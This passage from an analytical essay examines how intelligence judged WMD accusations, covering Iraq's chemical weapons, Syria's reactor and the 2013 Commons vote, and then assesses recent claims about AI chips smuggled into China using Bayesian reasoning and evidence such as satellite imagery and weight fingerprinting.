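A less extreme version of the assumption is more tempting. Suppose an official thinks there is a 45% chance that Iraq has perfectly hidden weapons, a 45% chance that it has weapons hidden in the ordinary way, and a 10% chance that it has none. If a search with an 80% chance of finding the ordinary kind finds nothing, the probabilities become 70%, 14% and 16%. The official should be more confident that any weapons are perfectly hidden, but it is easy to miss that the probability of Iraq having weapons at all has dropped from 90% to 84%.

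The calculation is only as reliable as its starting assumption of a 45% probability of perfect concealment. To hide hundreds of tonnes perfectly, Iraq would have had to keep many people quiet for years and leave no traces that inspections or satellite images could reveal. Officials who thought Iraq could do this needed evidence other than the fact that inspectors had found nothing.

### Why Iraq looked guilty

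According to the ISG, Iraq chose in 1991 not to declare all its chemical weapons, because it expected the inspections to be brief and ineffective. After an especially intrusive search in late June, Iraq destroyed the weapons and precursors it had hidden. It kept some documents and equipment for another five years but did not restart production, because Saddam Hussein wanted the UN to lift its sanctions. The ISG interviewed 30 of about 60 leading chemical weapons scientists, and all denied doing any such work since 1990. They had an interest in saying so, but the ISG also relied on documents and physical searches, and it expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had no chemical weapons in its military stocks.

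The CIA came to a similar view in a retrospective titled "No Large-Scale Chemical Warfare Efforts Since Early 1990s", which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) appended to its report.

Iraq had been hiding things for years, as the inspectors suspected, but after 1991 it was mostly hiding the history of its weapons programmes. When Hussein Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq had to admit to biological weapons and to much more VX than it had declared. Each admission showed that it had lied earlier, so its later denials, which were largely true, persuaded almost nobody.

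Saddam also had reasons to look dangerous. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iran, his principal enemy, was the main motive for his policy on such weapons. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and Iran might be bolder if it learned that he had none. A disarmed Iraq could therefore want to satisfy the UN just enough to end sanctions while leaving Iran unsure. That makes Iraq's evasiveness weaker evidence that it had weapons. If an Iraq with weapons would have been evasive 90% of the time, and a disarmed Iraq afraid of Iran 60% of the time, evasiveness should raise a 50% suspicion only to 60%.

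A good objection to this explanation is that by early 2003 a large American force was preparing to invade, and Iran was surely the lesser danger, so a rational leader with nothing to hide would have told the inspectors everything. Iraq did cooperate more as the invasion approached, but its cooperation was late and incomplete. Saddam may have misjudged the American threat. His scientists may also have been too frightened to speak freely, even if doing so would have helped him. Analysts could not easily have known this, and they had some reason to think that only a guilty government would take such a risk.

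Several of Iraq's own generals and some senior defence officials believed that the regime had a plan to use chemical weapons to defend Baghdad, although they knew nothing of it themselves. American analysts had heard that crossing a "red line" around the city would trigger a chemical attack, but a senior Iraqi officer told the ISG that it was the line at which units would stop retreating.

The ISG concluded that Saddam intended to resume the chemical weapons programme once sanctions ended and conditions were favourable, and that improvements to Iraq's chemical industry after 1996 would have helped. It described the evidence that he had preserved expertise and equipment as extensive but "fragmentary and circumstantial". If the ISG was right, Iraq was a long-term risk, and the agencies had good reason to worry about its intentions. But Saddam could have had those intentions for years without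 possessing any chemical weapons, and the UN could have kept inspectors and sanctions in place to stop him acting on them.

### The old munitions

Coalition forces did find chemical weapons in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group recovered dozens of old munitions, and American and Iraqi troops kept finding more long after it had finished. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs between 2004 and 2011, some of which had injured soldiers. Some people took such discoveries as proof that the prewar intelligence had been right.

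All of these weapons dated from before 1991. Iraq had made, moved, buried and used well over 100,000 chemical munitions and kept poor records, so some were bound to be left behind. UNMOVIC had already written that the warheads it found in January 2003 could mean Iraq had no complete and accurate inventory of them. Some of the weapons that inspectors had listed as unaccounted for probably did still exist, but as lost or abandoned weapons that nobody in the regime was keeping ready for use.

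Old shells could have been left behind by either a hidden stockpile or careless disposal, so finding them is weak evidence for one over the other. Their dates of manufacture are much stronger evidence. If half of Iraq's chemical munitions had been new, as the NIE's estimate might suggest, the chance that 20 found at random would all be old is about one in a million. The finds were not random, and Iraq might have hidden new weapons more carefully than it had discarded old ones. But the ISG also looked for the factories, staff and supplies that new production would have needed, and found no credible sign that Iraq had restarted production.

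## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares eight accusations. The main claim appears to have been false in all but the North Korean uranium case, though the details of al-Shifa and the Niger affair remain in dispute. Sources count as independent only if, as far as the public record shows, they did not draw on each other.

| Claim | Main evidence | Independent sources | Dissent before action | Check on the spot before action | What the accuser did | Withdrawn? |
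|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe, 1993 | Unpublished intelligence | Unknown | None known | Yes, at Dammam | Shadowed and searched the ship | Officially, but some officials still believed it |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | Soil sample, informants | One sample, a few unconfirmed informants | Yes, over the link to bin Laden | No, only soil from outside the plant | Missile strike | No |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998 | Satellite images | Several clues, none specific to nuclear work | Agencies had not agreed | Yes, and again a year later | Bargained for access with food aid | Yes |
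| North Korean uranium, 2002 | Purchases, unpublished intelligence | Unknown | None known | No | Stopped fuel oil | No, and later largely supported |
| Iraq's tubes | One series of orders | One | Yes, Energy Department and INR | Yes, by the IAEA | Invasion | CIA analysts changed their minds, but the CIA had published no correction by March 2005 |
| Uranium from Niger | Reports based on forged documents | One, though Britain claimed others | Yes, INR | Yes, a CIA envoy and the IAEA | Invasion | By the CIA, not by Britain |
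| Iraq's mobile plants | Curveball | One, plus three weak ones | Yes, inside the CIA | Yes, by UNMOVIC | Invasion | Yes, in 2004 |
| Iraq's chemical stockpile | Accounting gaps, satellite images | Two main kinds of evidence, both ambiguous | None in the NIE | Yes, by UNMOVIC | Invasion | Yes, in a later CIA review |

In the Yinhe and Kumchang-ri cases, the United States accepted the results of a search, at least officially, and those two mistakes did the least damage. Inspectors also looked into all four claims about Iraq before the invasion, but the United States invaded anyway. An inspection can prevent a mistaken attack only if the accuser is willing to call off the attack when inspectors find nothing.

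### Four explanations

In at least three of the cases, officials or analysts counted dependent evidence as independent. They did this with the soil sample and the supposed ownership of al-Shifa, with the three reports about Niger, and with Curveball's account and the captured trailers.

This explanation does not fit the aluminium tubes. Everybody agreed that Iraq had ordered them, and ten more sources confirming the order would not have shown what the tubes were for. It does not fit Kumchang-ri well either, because the clues there were separate but weak. Five independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each give a combined ratio of only about 2.5.

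Another explanation is that the accused state's past made suspicion the default. In conclusions reproduced by OnTheIssues, the Senate committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active and growing programmes. It said this presumption led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to ignore or play down contrary evidence.

Nearly every state in the table had a bad record. North Korea's record also led American officials to suspect, correctly, that it was enriching uranium. A state's record helps explain why weak evidence convinced people, but it does not distinguish the false accusations from the true one.

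Treating denial as proof of deception did most of its harm in the Iraq case, where analysts dismissed Iraq's explanations for both the tubes and the trailers as cover stories. Something similar happened after the search of the Yinhe, when officials decided that the crew must have dumped the cargo. This reasoning cannot explain the decision to bomb al-Shifa, because the United States struck before Sudan had any accusation to deny. In the North Korean uranium case, an official appeared to admit the charge rather than deny it.

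The last explanation, that dissent did not reach the people making the decision, fits Curveball best, since the doubts about him inside the CIA never reached Powell. The dissent over the tubes did appear in the body of the NIE, but neither President Bush nor Condoleezza Rice read the whole estimate at the time, according to Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*. Before the al-Shifa strike, McCarthy's warning reached Berger, who supported the strike despite it, but Berger never learned that the plant made medicines.

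The false accusations do not all have the same cause. Better procedures, such as tracing every report to its original source, could address some of these causes. They would help much less if officials had already decided what they wanted to hear, as critics of the Bush administration allege about Iraq.

### The dispute over political pressure

The WMD Commission "found no evidence of political pressure to influence" the prewar assessments, a finding that The New York Sun's *The Robb-Silberman Report* quoted with approval. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee also found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Democrats on the committee objected that this left out the atmosphere analysts had worked in, when senior officials were already forcefully stating their own conclusions in public.

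Some analysts reported pressure, mostly over whether Iraq had links to al-Qaeda. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, they said they were repeatedly told to reread old reports for connections they might have missed. None said they had changed a judgement as a result. A senior CIA terrorism analyst said he had felt intense pressure "to ensure we got this one right".

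These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the inquiries could expect to hear mostly denials whether or not the pressure had worked. Few analysts would want to tell a Senate committee that they had changed their judgement to please the White House, and those who had done so gradually might not have noticed.

Both inquiries were also limited in scope. Voice of America (2005) reported that Laurence Silberman, the WMD Commission's co-chairman, said the president's order had not told the commission to examine how policymakers used intelligence. The commission called this a "separate issue" in a footnote to its report, quoted in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*. The Senate committee postponed the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence, and did not publish its answer until 2008. The Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report,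 Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* noted that, for some critics, the narrow mandate was bound to make the commission's conclusions questionable. That criticism is too harsh on the commission's finding about the analysts, which was within its mandate, but the finding does not clear the people who gave the speeches.

Paul Pillar, the former CIA official who had also written about al-Shifa, coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments of Iraq from 2000 to 2005. In a 2006 article in Foreign Affairs, he wrote that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment until a year into the war. Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) said this sentence was all one needed to know about the role of intelligence in the decision to invade. The history of the NIE supports Pillar's account. Congress, not the administration, requested the estimate in September 2002, and Vice President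 Cheney had said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the estimate was finished.

Pillar accused the administration of choosing unrepresentative pieces of raw intelligence for its public case, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*. He also said reports that suited the administration's policy got through the agencies' internal review more easily. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* replied that, if so, the agencies had politicised the intelligence themselves.

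That may be right about who did the filtering, but reviewers can respond to what they think the White House wants without being ordered to. The effect can be large. Suppose analysts write ten reports, five suggesting that Iraq has weapons and five suggesting that it does not. If reviewers pass 80% of the welcome reports and 40% of the unwelcome ones, policymakers receive four reports suggesting that Iraq has weapons and two suggesting that it does not. Evenly balanced evidence now looks two to one. Investigators who asked analysts whether they had changed their judgements would miss this, because none of them had.

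Political scientist Joshua Rovner goes further in *Fixing the Facts*, arguing that pressure from the Bush administration contributed to the flawed intelligence. He also compares the American case with Britain's between 1998 and 2003. The book's abstract, on the website of Ohio State University's Mershon Center, presents this as a challenge to the official inquiries. In an SMU interview, *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, he complained that people constantly use the word "politicization" without defining it. He said some apply it whenever intelligence and policy overlap, which makes politicization almost impossible to avoid, while others think it too unavoidable to be worth discussing.

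Rovner blames poor information as well as pressure. According to *Why U.S. intelligence is right about Iran* (Rovner, 2015), analysts in 2002 had very little reliable information, especially because inspectors had been out of Iraq for years. The two causes are connected, since an analyst with solid evidence can resist a superior's preferences more easily than one who is guessing.

Curveball told most of his story in 2000 and 2001, and the CIA settled on its theory about the tubes in 2001, so the 2002 campaign for war cannot have created either mistake. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said the sudden hardening of the agencies' views in the October 2002 NIE "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. New satellite photographs of tanker trucks offer a competing explanation for the shift on chemical weapons.

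On the public record, political pressure probably did not cause the main errors, but it made people less willing to correct them. The Energy Department, for example, had not wanted to contradict the nuclear case before a war. Cirincione (2005) thought the most damning evidence was that two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" about Curveball. But that dispute took place after the invasion, and the analysts' own managers had reputations to protect, so it is weak evidence that the White House shaped the NIE.

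### A wrong conclusion or too much confidence

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, was more forgiving of the analysts. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (Jervis, 2006), a review of the main American and British inquiries, he argued that Iraq's history and behaviour made it reasonable to conclude that it had active weapons programmes. He thought the agencies should have been much less certain, but that better analysis would have lowered their confidence without leading them to the opposite conclusion.

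A wrong answer does not by itself show that the reasoning was bad. The NIE's many errors are also weaker evidence of bad reasoning than the same number of independent errors would be, because most of the mistaken judgments relied on one assumption about Iraq and were likely to be right or wrong together.

The strongest reply to Jervis's argument is to take the claims one at a time. His argument works well for chemical weapons, where hardly anybody in the American agencies held the correct view in October 2002, but badly for the nuclear programme. INR used the same intelligence as everyone else and rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding that programme, and the government's best centrifuge specialists had correctly explained what the tubes were for, so a careful reader of the evidence could have preferred the right answer.

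The argument also weakens with time. The conclusions may have been the most plausible ones in October 2002, but inspectors tested them over the next five months, and by March 2003 the IAEA had rejected the evidence for both main nuclear claims. An analyst whose only mistake was overconfidence should have become less confident that winter, but in January the agencies removed "probably" from their estimate of the chemical stockpile.

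More modest wording might not have prevented the war. A writer at Duck of Minerva argues, against Jervis, that honest errors by the agencies cannot be blamed for the invasion, because the administration was already promoting the war before the NIE existed. But Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received correct intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. An estimate that expressed proper doubts would have been less persuasive against war than a correct one, but it might still have changed some members' votes.

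### What a list of mistakes leaves out

The table cannot show how often accusations of this kind are false. Seven of the eight accusations were included because they went wrong or probably did. The table leaves out most accusations that proved correct, and it cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered.

The same problem affects the four explanations. If the accused state had a bad record in nine out of ten false accusations and also in nine out of ten true ones, the record would not help anyone tell them apart. To learn which warning signs matter, a researcher needs a comparable set of true accusations. The table has only one, North Korean enrichment, and the public knows too little about the intelligence behind it to learn much from the comparison.

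The missing cases could also change the policy lesson. Someone who studied only what American agencies missed in Iraq before 1991 would want analysts to accuse more readily, which is roughly what they did in 2002. Friedman's study of national security officials did not select judgements for being wrong, and it still found that officials were especially prone to false positives. But most judgements officials make are not about hidden weapons, so the study only partly answers the objection.

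The cases can still show how errors happen, since a forged document is bad evidence however many other accusations were sound.

Syria's nuclear reactor is the best-documented contrast. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. In April 2008 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) announced that the building had been a secret reactor capable of producing plutonium. Intelligence officials explained the evidence to reporters the same day in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

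The agencies had reached their conclusion slowly. They traced contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists back to about 1997, and by 2003 they thought the contacts were probably nuclear but did not know what or where the project was. In 2005 they learned of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building there, but the images showed none of the obvious signs of a reactor, such as a cooling system or a big electricity supply.

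In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of ground-level photographs, taken inside and outside the building over a period of time. They showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and a pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, much like those in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls with the satellite images to confirm that the photographs showed the same building. They also considered other uses, but the site had no power lines for an electricity plant, no fuel storage for an oil-fired one and no pipes for irrigation.

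A skilled forger with access to satellite images might have passed the test of doors and windows, but could not have arranged the result of a later test. Analysts had built a computer model of the reactor from the photographs, and when Syria demolished the ruins in October 2007, the heavy concrete structures this exposed were where the model had placed them.

The officials gave each part of the claim its own level of confidence:

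| Claim | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for years | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards |
| The plutonium was for weapons | Low |

The last rating puzzled reporters, because the same officials said they believed the reactor was for weapons and could see no other purpose for it. The officials explained that "low" described how much direct evidence they had, as they had not found a plant to extract the plutonium or any work on a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* also pointed out this gap between the physical evidence and the conclusion.

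This use of "low confidence" is confusing, since most people would take it to mean that the claim is probably false. But it made clear that the inference about weapons was less certain than what the photographs showed. In 2002 the agencies had lost track of that kind of uncertainty as they based one judgement on another. One of the officials said that separating evidence from assessment was a lesson from "previous experience".

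Syria denied the charge, buried the site and at first kept the IAEA out. Officials said this behaviour, if anything, strengthened their suspicion. They had better grounds for saying so than analysts of Iraq did, because they already had strong evidence of a reactor apart from Syria's behaviour. The IAEA's director promised in 2008 to investigate the American information, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

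An accusation can be right without a prior inspection, as this one was. No inspector entered the building before Israel bombed it. But being right about the reactor did not settle whether bombing it was the right response. The United States had been considering diplomacy backed by the threat of force to get the reactor dismantled. Israel did not wait, and the officials said it had neither asked for nor received American approval.

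### The British vote on Syria in 2013

A false accusation can also make a later, better-founded one harder to believe. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and three hospitals received about 3,600 patients in three hours. Prime Minister David Cameron recalled Parliament and asked it to support, in principle, a military response against the Syrian government. He promised a second vote before Britain joined any strike.

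Cameron told MPs that "the well of public opinion was well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode," according to the House of Commons' *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013). He published the conclusions of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepares the British agencies' shared assessments. The JIC judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible and saw no plausible alternative. Cameron stressed that this was a judgement and that nobody could be completely certain.

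The Commons rejected David Cameron's motion by 285 votes to 272 (UK Parliament, *House of Commons debate on Syria*, 2013). No prime minister had lost a vote on military action since 1782. President Obama then postponed American strikes indefinitely (Strong, *Interpreting the Syria vote*, 2015).

Iraq clearly affected the argument. Videos and witnesses had shown that somebody had used chemical weapons, but no public evidence proved who. MPs had to trust the intelligence on that point, and many did not. Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary during the invasion of Iraq, said that the intelligence failure there had raised the bar for any later case for military action. Cheryl Gillan, a Conservative, refused to "be duped again". Strong found that some MPs distrusted claims from secret intelligence because they could not check them.

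It is harder to say that Iraq decided the vote. *Precedents, parliaments, and foreign policy* (Kaarbo and Kenealy, 2016) treats it as one contributing factor and gives more weight to splits inside the governing parties and to Cameron's poor preparation. Thirty Conservatives voted against him, many of them long-standing critics of his leadership. Only 31 of the 57 Liberal Democrats, his coalition partners, supported the motion. The whips started courting doubters much too late. Labour withdrew its support shortly before the debate, and most MPs who voted followed their party.

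Many opponents also had objections unrelated to who had carried out the attack, doubting that limited strikes would achieve anything or fearing that Britain would be drawn into the civil war. Labour's own motion, which also failed, left open the use of force after the UN inspectors had reported, so most MPs voted for one of two motions that kept military action possible.

Cameron lost by 13 votes, so he would have won if seven of his opponents had changed sides. Distrust left over from Iraq could easily have turned seven MPs against him, but better party management could also have won seven over. Cameron might well have won without the Iraq war, but the war alone was not enough to defeat him.

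It also did not stop Parliament from supporting military action later. In September 2014 MPs approved air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq. Ministers hardly needed secret intelligence that time, because the group had published videos of its own killings. *Does Parliament decide on war?* (Strong, 2023) notes that in 2018 Theresa May, Cameron's successor, joined strikes on Syria over chemical weapons without asking Parliament first. She won a vote afterwards with help from Conservatives who had opposed Cameron, according to *UK intervention in Syria* (British Politics and Policy at LSE, 2021).

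## Claims of hidden AI chips since 2025

Although no treaty limits AI chips yet, American officials, executives and researchers have already claimed that Chinese companies hold large numbers of chips that US law forbids them to have. Some of these claims are probably true, but others rest on the kind of weak evidence that was used to accuse Iraq and North Korea.

### What the United States forbids

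AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies use thousands of them together in data centres to train and run AI systems. Governments count them because a country's supply of chips limits how many advanced AI systems it can build and use. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), for example, counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as 2.53 H100s.

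In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a year later it extended the rules to weaker versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. It has since loosened them. According to Mahadik's *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, by November 2026 Nvidia could sell China its H20 and H200 chips if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, but could not sell its more advanced Blackwell chips. Chinese companies are generally allowed to rent computing power in other countries, including on Blackwells. China never agreed to these limits, and selling restricted chips is legal inside the country, so smuggling them in breaks American law but does not break a promise by the Chinese government.

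### How many chips smugglers have moved

In April 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate, *Diversion and resale*. It began with a list of allegations from indictments and press investigations, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total. In the larger one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly claim only that $510 million of servers reached China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the chips did. In the second case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not show where the other 50,000 went. Assuming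 they are in China would repeat the mistake analysts made over Iraq's chemical weapons, when they treated "not accounted for" as "still held". Epoch AI avoids this mistake by including zero in its range for Megaspeed.

A very cautious reader could leave out Megaspeed and count only the $510 million from the Supermicro case. If those servers held a typical mix of the company's chips, the total would fall from 282,000 chips to about 59,000. But smugglers also move chips that nobody detects, so Epoch AI estimated the full amount in two ways.

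One method of estimating chip smuggling follows chips as they leave legal supply chains. It discounts the allegations for error, then scales them up for undetected cases. Epoch AI guessed that investigators detect about 25% of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It had no direct measurement of this rate and drew partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 detected H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

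The other method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were probably between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For both methods, a computer repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain quantities and recorded the resulting totals.

| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
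|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range starts higher than either of the others because Epoch AI averaged the two methods. Averaging justifies a narrower range when the methods' errors are independent, but these two share some cases and both rely on press reports. The range in the last row may therefore be too narrow.

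Two earlier estimates gave similar results, though they are not really independent checks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built his own estimate from that one, and Epoch AI also based much of its grey-market model on the think tank's estimate.

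Epoch AI's figures imply that China also had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Even if that number were exact, China's total at the end of 2025 could have been anywhere from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million. If the government declared 1.5 million, it might be telling the truth or hiding 1.3 million, about twice what the American AI company xAI had at the time, and no one could tell which from the estimate. Accusers and defenders could cite opposite ends of the same study's range.

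Starting from Nvidia's sales does not solve the problem, because the company had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and losing track of 2% of them would create a gap of 260,000. American authorities have gathered better evidence on individual shipments by hiding location trackers in them (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in*). A tracker can show that a particular server went to China. But the authorities use trackers only on shipments they already suspect, so the share of tracked shipments that are diverted is a poor guide to the share among other shipments.

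The estimate also stops at the end of 2025 and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A count of the chips inside China therefore does not measure how much computing power its companies can use.

### DeepSeek and the 50,000 H100s

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that rivalled the best American ones. Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He said DeepSeek could not talk about them because of export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously" on X, which spread the claim further but added no evidence.

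In the remarks Fortune quoted, Wang did not explain how he knew. He was also hardly neutral, since he described competition with China as an "AI war" in the same interview, according to Newsio (2025). His explanation for DeepSeek's silence made the claim hard to test, because a company would not announce 50,000 banned chips whether or not it had them.

DeepSeek said it had used much less hardware. It trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek allegedly used banned chips, says Scale AI CEO* (2025) reports DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for the training, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips.

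DeepSeek's figures and Wang's can both be true. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 chips for one training run, while Wang said it had 50,000 in total.

Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied "fully" with the export rules, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. But Nvidia makes money from selling to China and would face awkward questions if its chips had got there illegally.

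Wang could also have been roughly right about the number of chips and wrong about the type. The H100 and H800 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023. Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that Nvidia sold "an enormous number" of H800s and similar chips to China in that period. Allen had no exact figure, but Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over the year. Someone who heard that DeepSeek owned tens of thousands of Hopper chips might easily have taken them for H100s, though nobody has shown that Wang made this mistake.

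According to CSET, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 20,000 Hopper chips, half of them H100s. If DeepSeek had exactly 10,000 H100s, Wang was right that it had restricted chips but overstated their number fivefold. But Patel's figure was a minimum, and "access" could include chips that DeepSeek rented abroad.

The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 50,000. A November 2026 study of DeepSeek's models found that the company had trained V3 on Hopper chips, but the study's method cannot distinguish an H100 from an H800.

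### Smuggled Blackwells and "phantom data centers"

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported a more specific accusation, citing six unnamed people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Smugglers had supposedly installed the chips in data centres in countries that could legally buy them, then taken the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) said that they dismantled the servers after the equipment had passed inspection. The Decoder said that the scheme reportedly relied on servers with eight chips each, which are easier to transport.

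Nvidia replied that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips of 'phantom datacenters'" built to deceive it and then moved elsewhere. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Denies Claims Of DeepSeek Using Banned Blackwell AI Chips*, which relayed the statement from CNBC.

Despite that headline, Nvidia did not deny that DeepSeek had the chips. It said only that it had seen no evidence of the scheme, which could mean that there was no scheme or that the scheme had worked. News of a large operation might have leaked, so Nvidia's lack of evidence counts slightly against the story. The story is supported by six sources, but readers cannot tell whether all six knew about the chips directly or some had heard about them from the others.

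In February 2026 a senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) called this confirmation by the US government. The official's claim was stronger than another anonymous rumour, but outsiders could not check whether the official had separate evidence or was relying on the same sources as The Information. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and the Chinese embassy criticised American export controls without addressing the accusation.

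The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model. A researcher found some of these signs, but if they had been missing, people who believed the accusation could have treated their absence as expected.

On 12 November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a study of models whose weights are public. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model works. Developers set them to random values before training, and the exact values depend partly on the chip that generates them. The researchers recovered traces of these starting values and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April by four Chinese companies, including two versions of DeepSeek's V4, matched Blackwell chips. For some models, the researchers also reproduced the match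 on real Blackwell chips.

The group had tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. That record alone cannot rule out an error rate as high as about 12%, but the true rate is probably much lower because reproducing many random values by accident would be very unlikely. Other researchers can also check the method because the weights are public, whereas nobody outside the CIA could check the soil from al-Shifa.

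The study makes smuggling more likely but still does not show that it happened, because it cannot distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones. Nvidia may legally sell Blackwells to data centres in Malaysia, for example, and Chinese companies can use them there. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 50% chance that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells in China, a 30% chance that it rented them abroad and a 20% chance that it used none. If the fingerprints rule out the last possibility, the chance of smuggling rises to about 63% and the chance of renting to about 38%.

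The chips that V4 matched do not fit the smuggling story perfectly. The smaller version matched the B200 or B300, which can come in servers of eight chips, as The Decoder described. The larger version matched the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia most commonly supplies in racks of 72. DeepSeek could have obtained both kinds illegally, or trained one version in China and the other abroad.

It is now likely that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. The claim that it smuggled them into China comes from unnamed sources, one of them an official. The claim may well be true, but nobody has published evidence of where the chips were.

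### What a satellite can see of a data centre

If the Blackwells are in Inner Mongolia, a satellite could photograph the building around them but not the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much such photographs reveal. A large AI data centre has a big main hall, usually with substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment around it. Photographs taken over several months can show the builders clearing the site, laying foundations and adding the roof. A photograph taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

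Once a data centre's roof is finished, ordinary satellite cameras cannot show how many chips are inside, which company made them or what they are used for. Small data centres can occupy existing offices or industrial buildings with no distinctive features. An analyst who doesn't know where to look may be unable to tell even a huge one from other large buildings. Some data centres also keep their substations and chillers indoors.

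xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, gives an idea of the possible error. From the visible cooling equipment, Epoch AI estimated that it used between 200 and 500 megawatts, while the published plans gave 300. Turning power into computing capacity adds more uncertainty, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Using Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, 200 megawatts could run about 140,000 H100s, while 500 megawatts could run GB200s equal to about 600,000. An analyst who did not know which chips were inside could therefore be wrong by a factor of four, even at a site with no secrets about its location or purpose.

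Images are more useful for checking claims about things outdoors. The local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. Analysts could also have counted them in satellite images.

A mismatch between a statement and satellite images can also have an innocent cause. The company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that its "steel structures" were complete. Satellite images showed that the foundations were still unfinished that month and the steelwork was nearing completion in August. The company may have exaggerated its progress for publicity or used "steel structures" in another sense. An analyst who already suspected it of hiding something could have read the mismatch as deception.

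Cameras that detect heat may help, since chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Such images might show whether a known data centre is running, but heat from a building could come from many kinds of machinery other than AI chips.

### The military complex near Beijing

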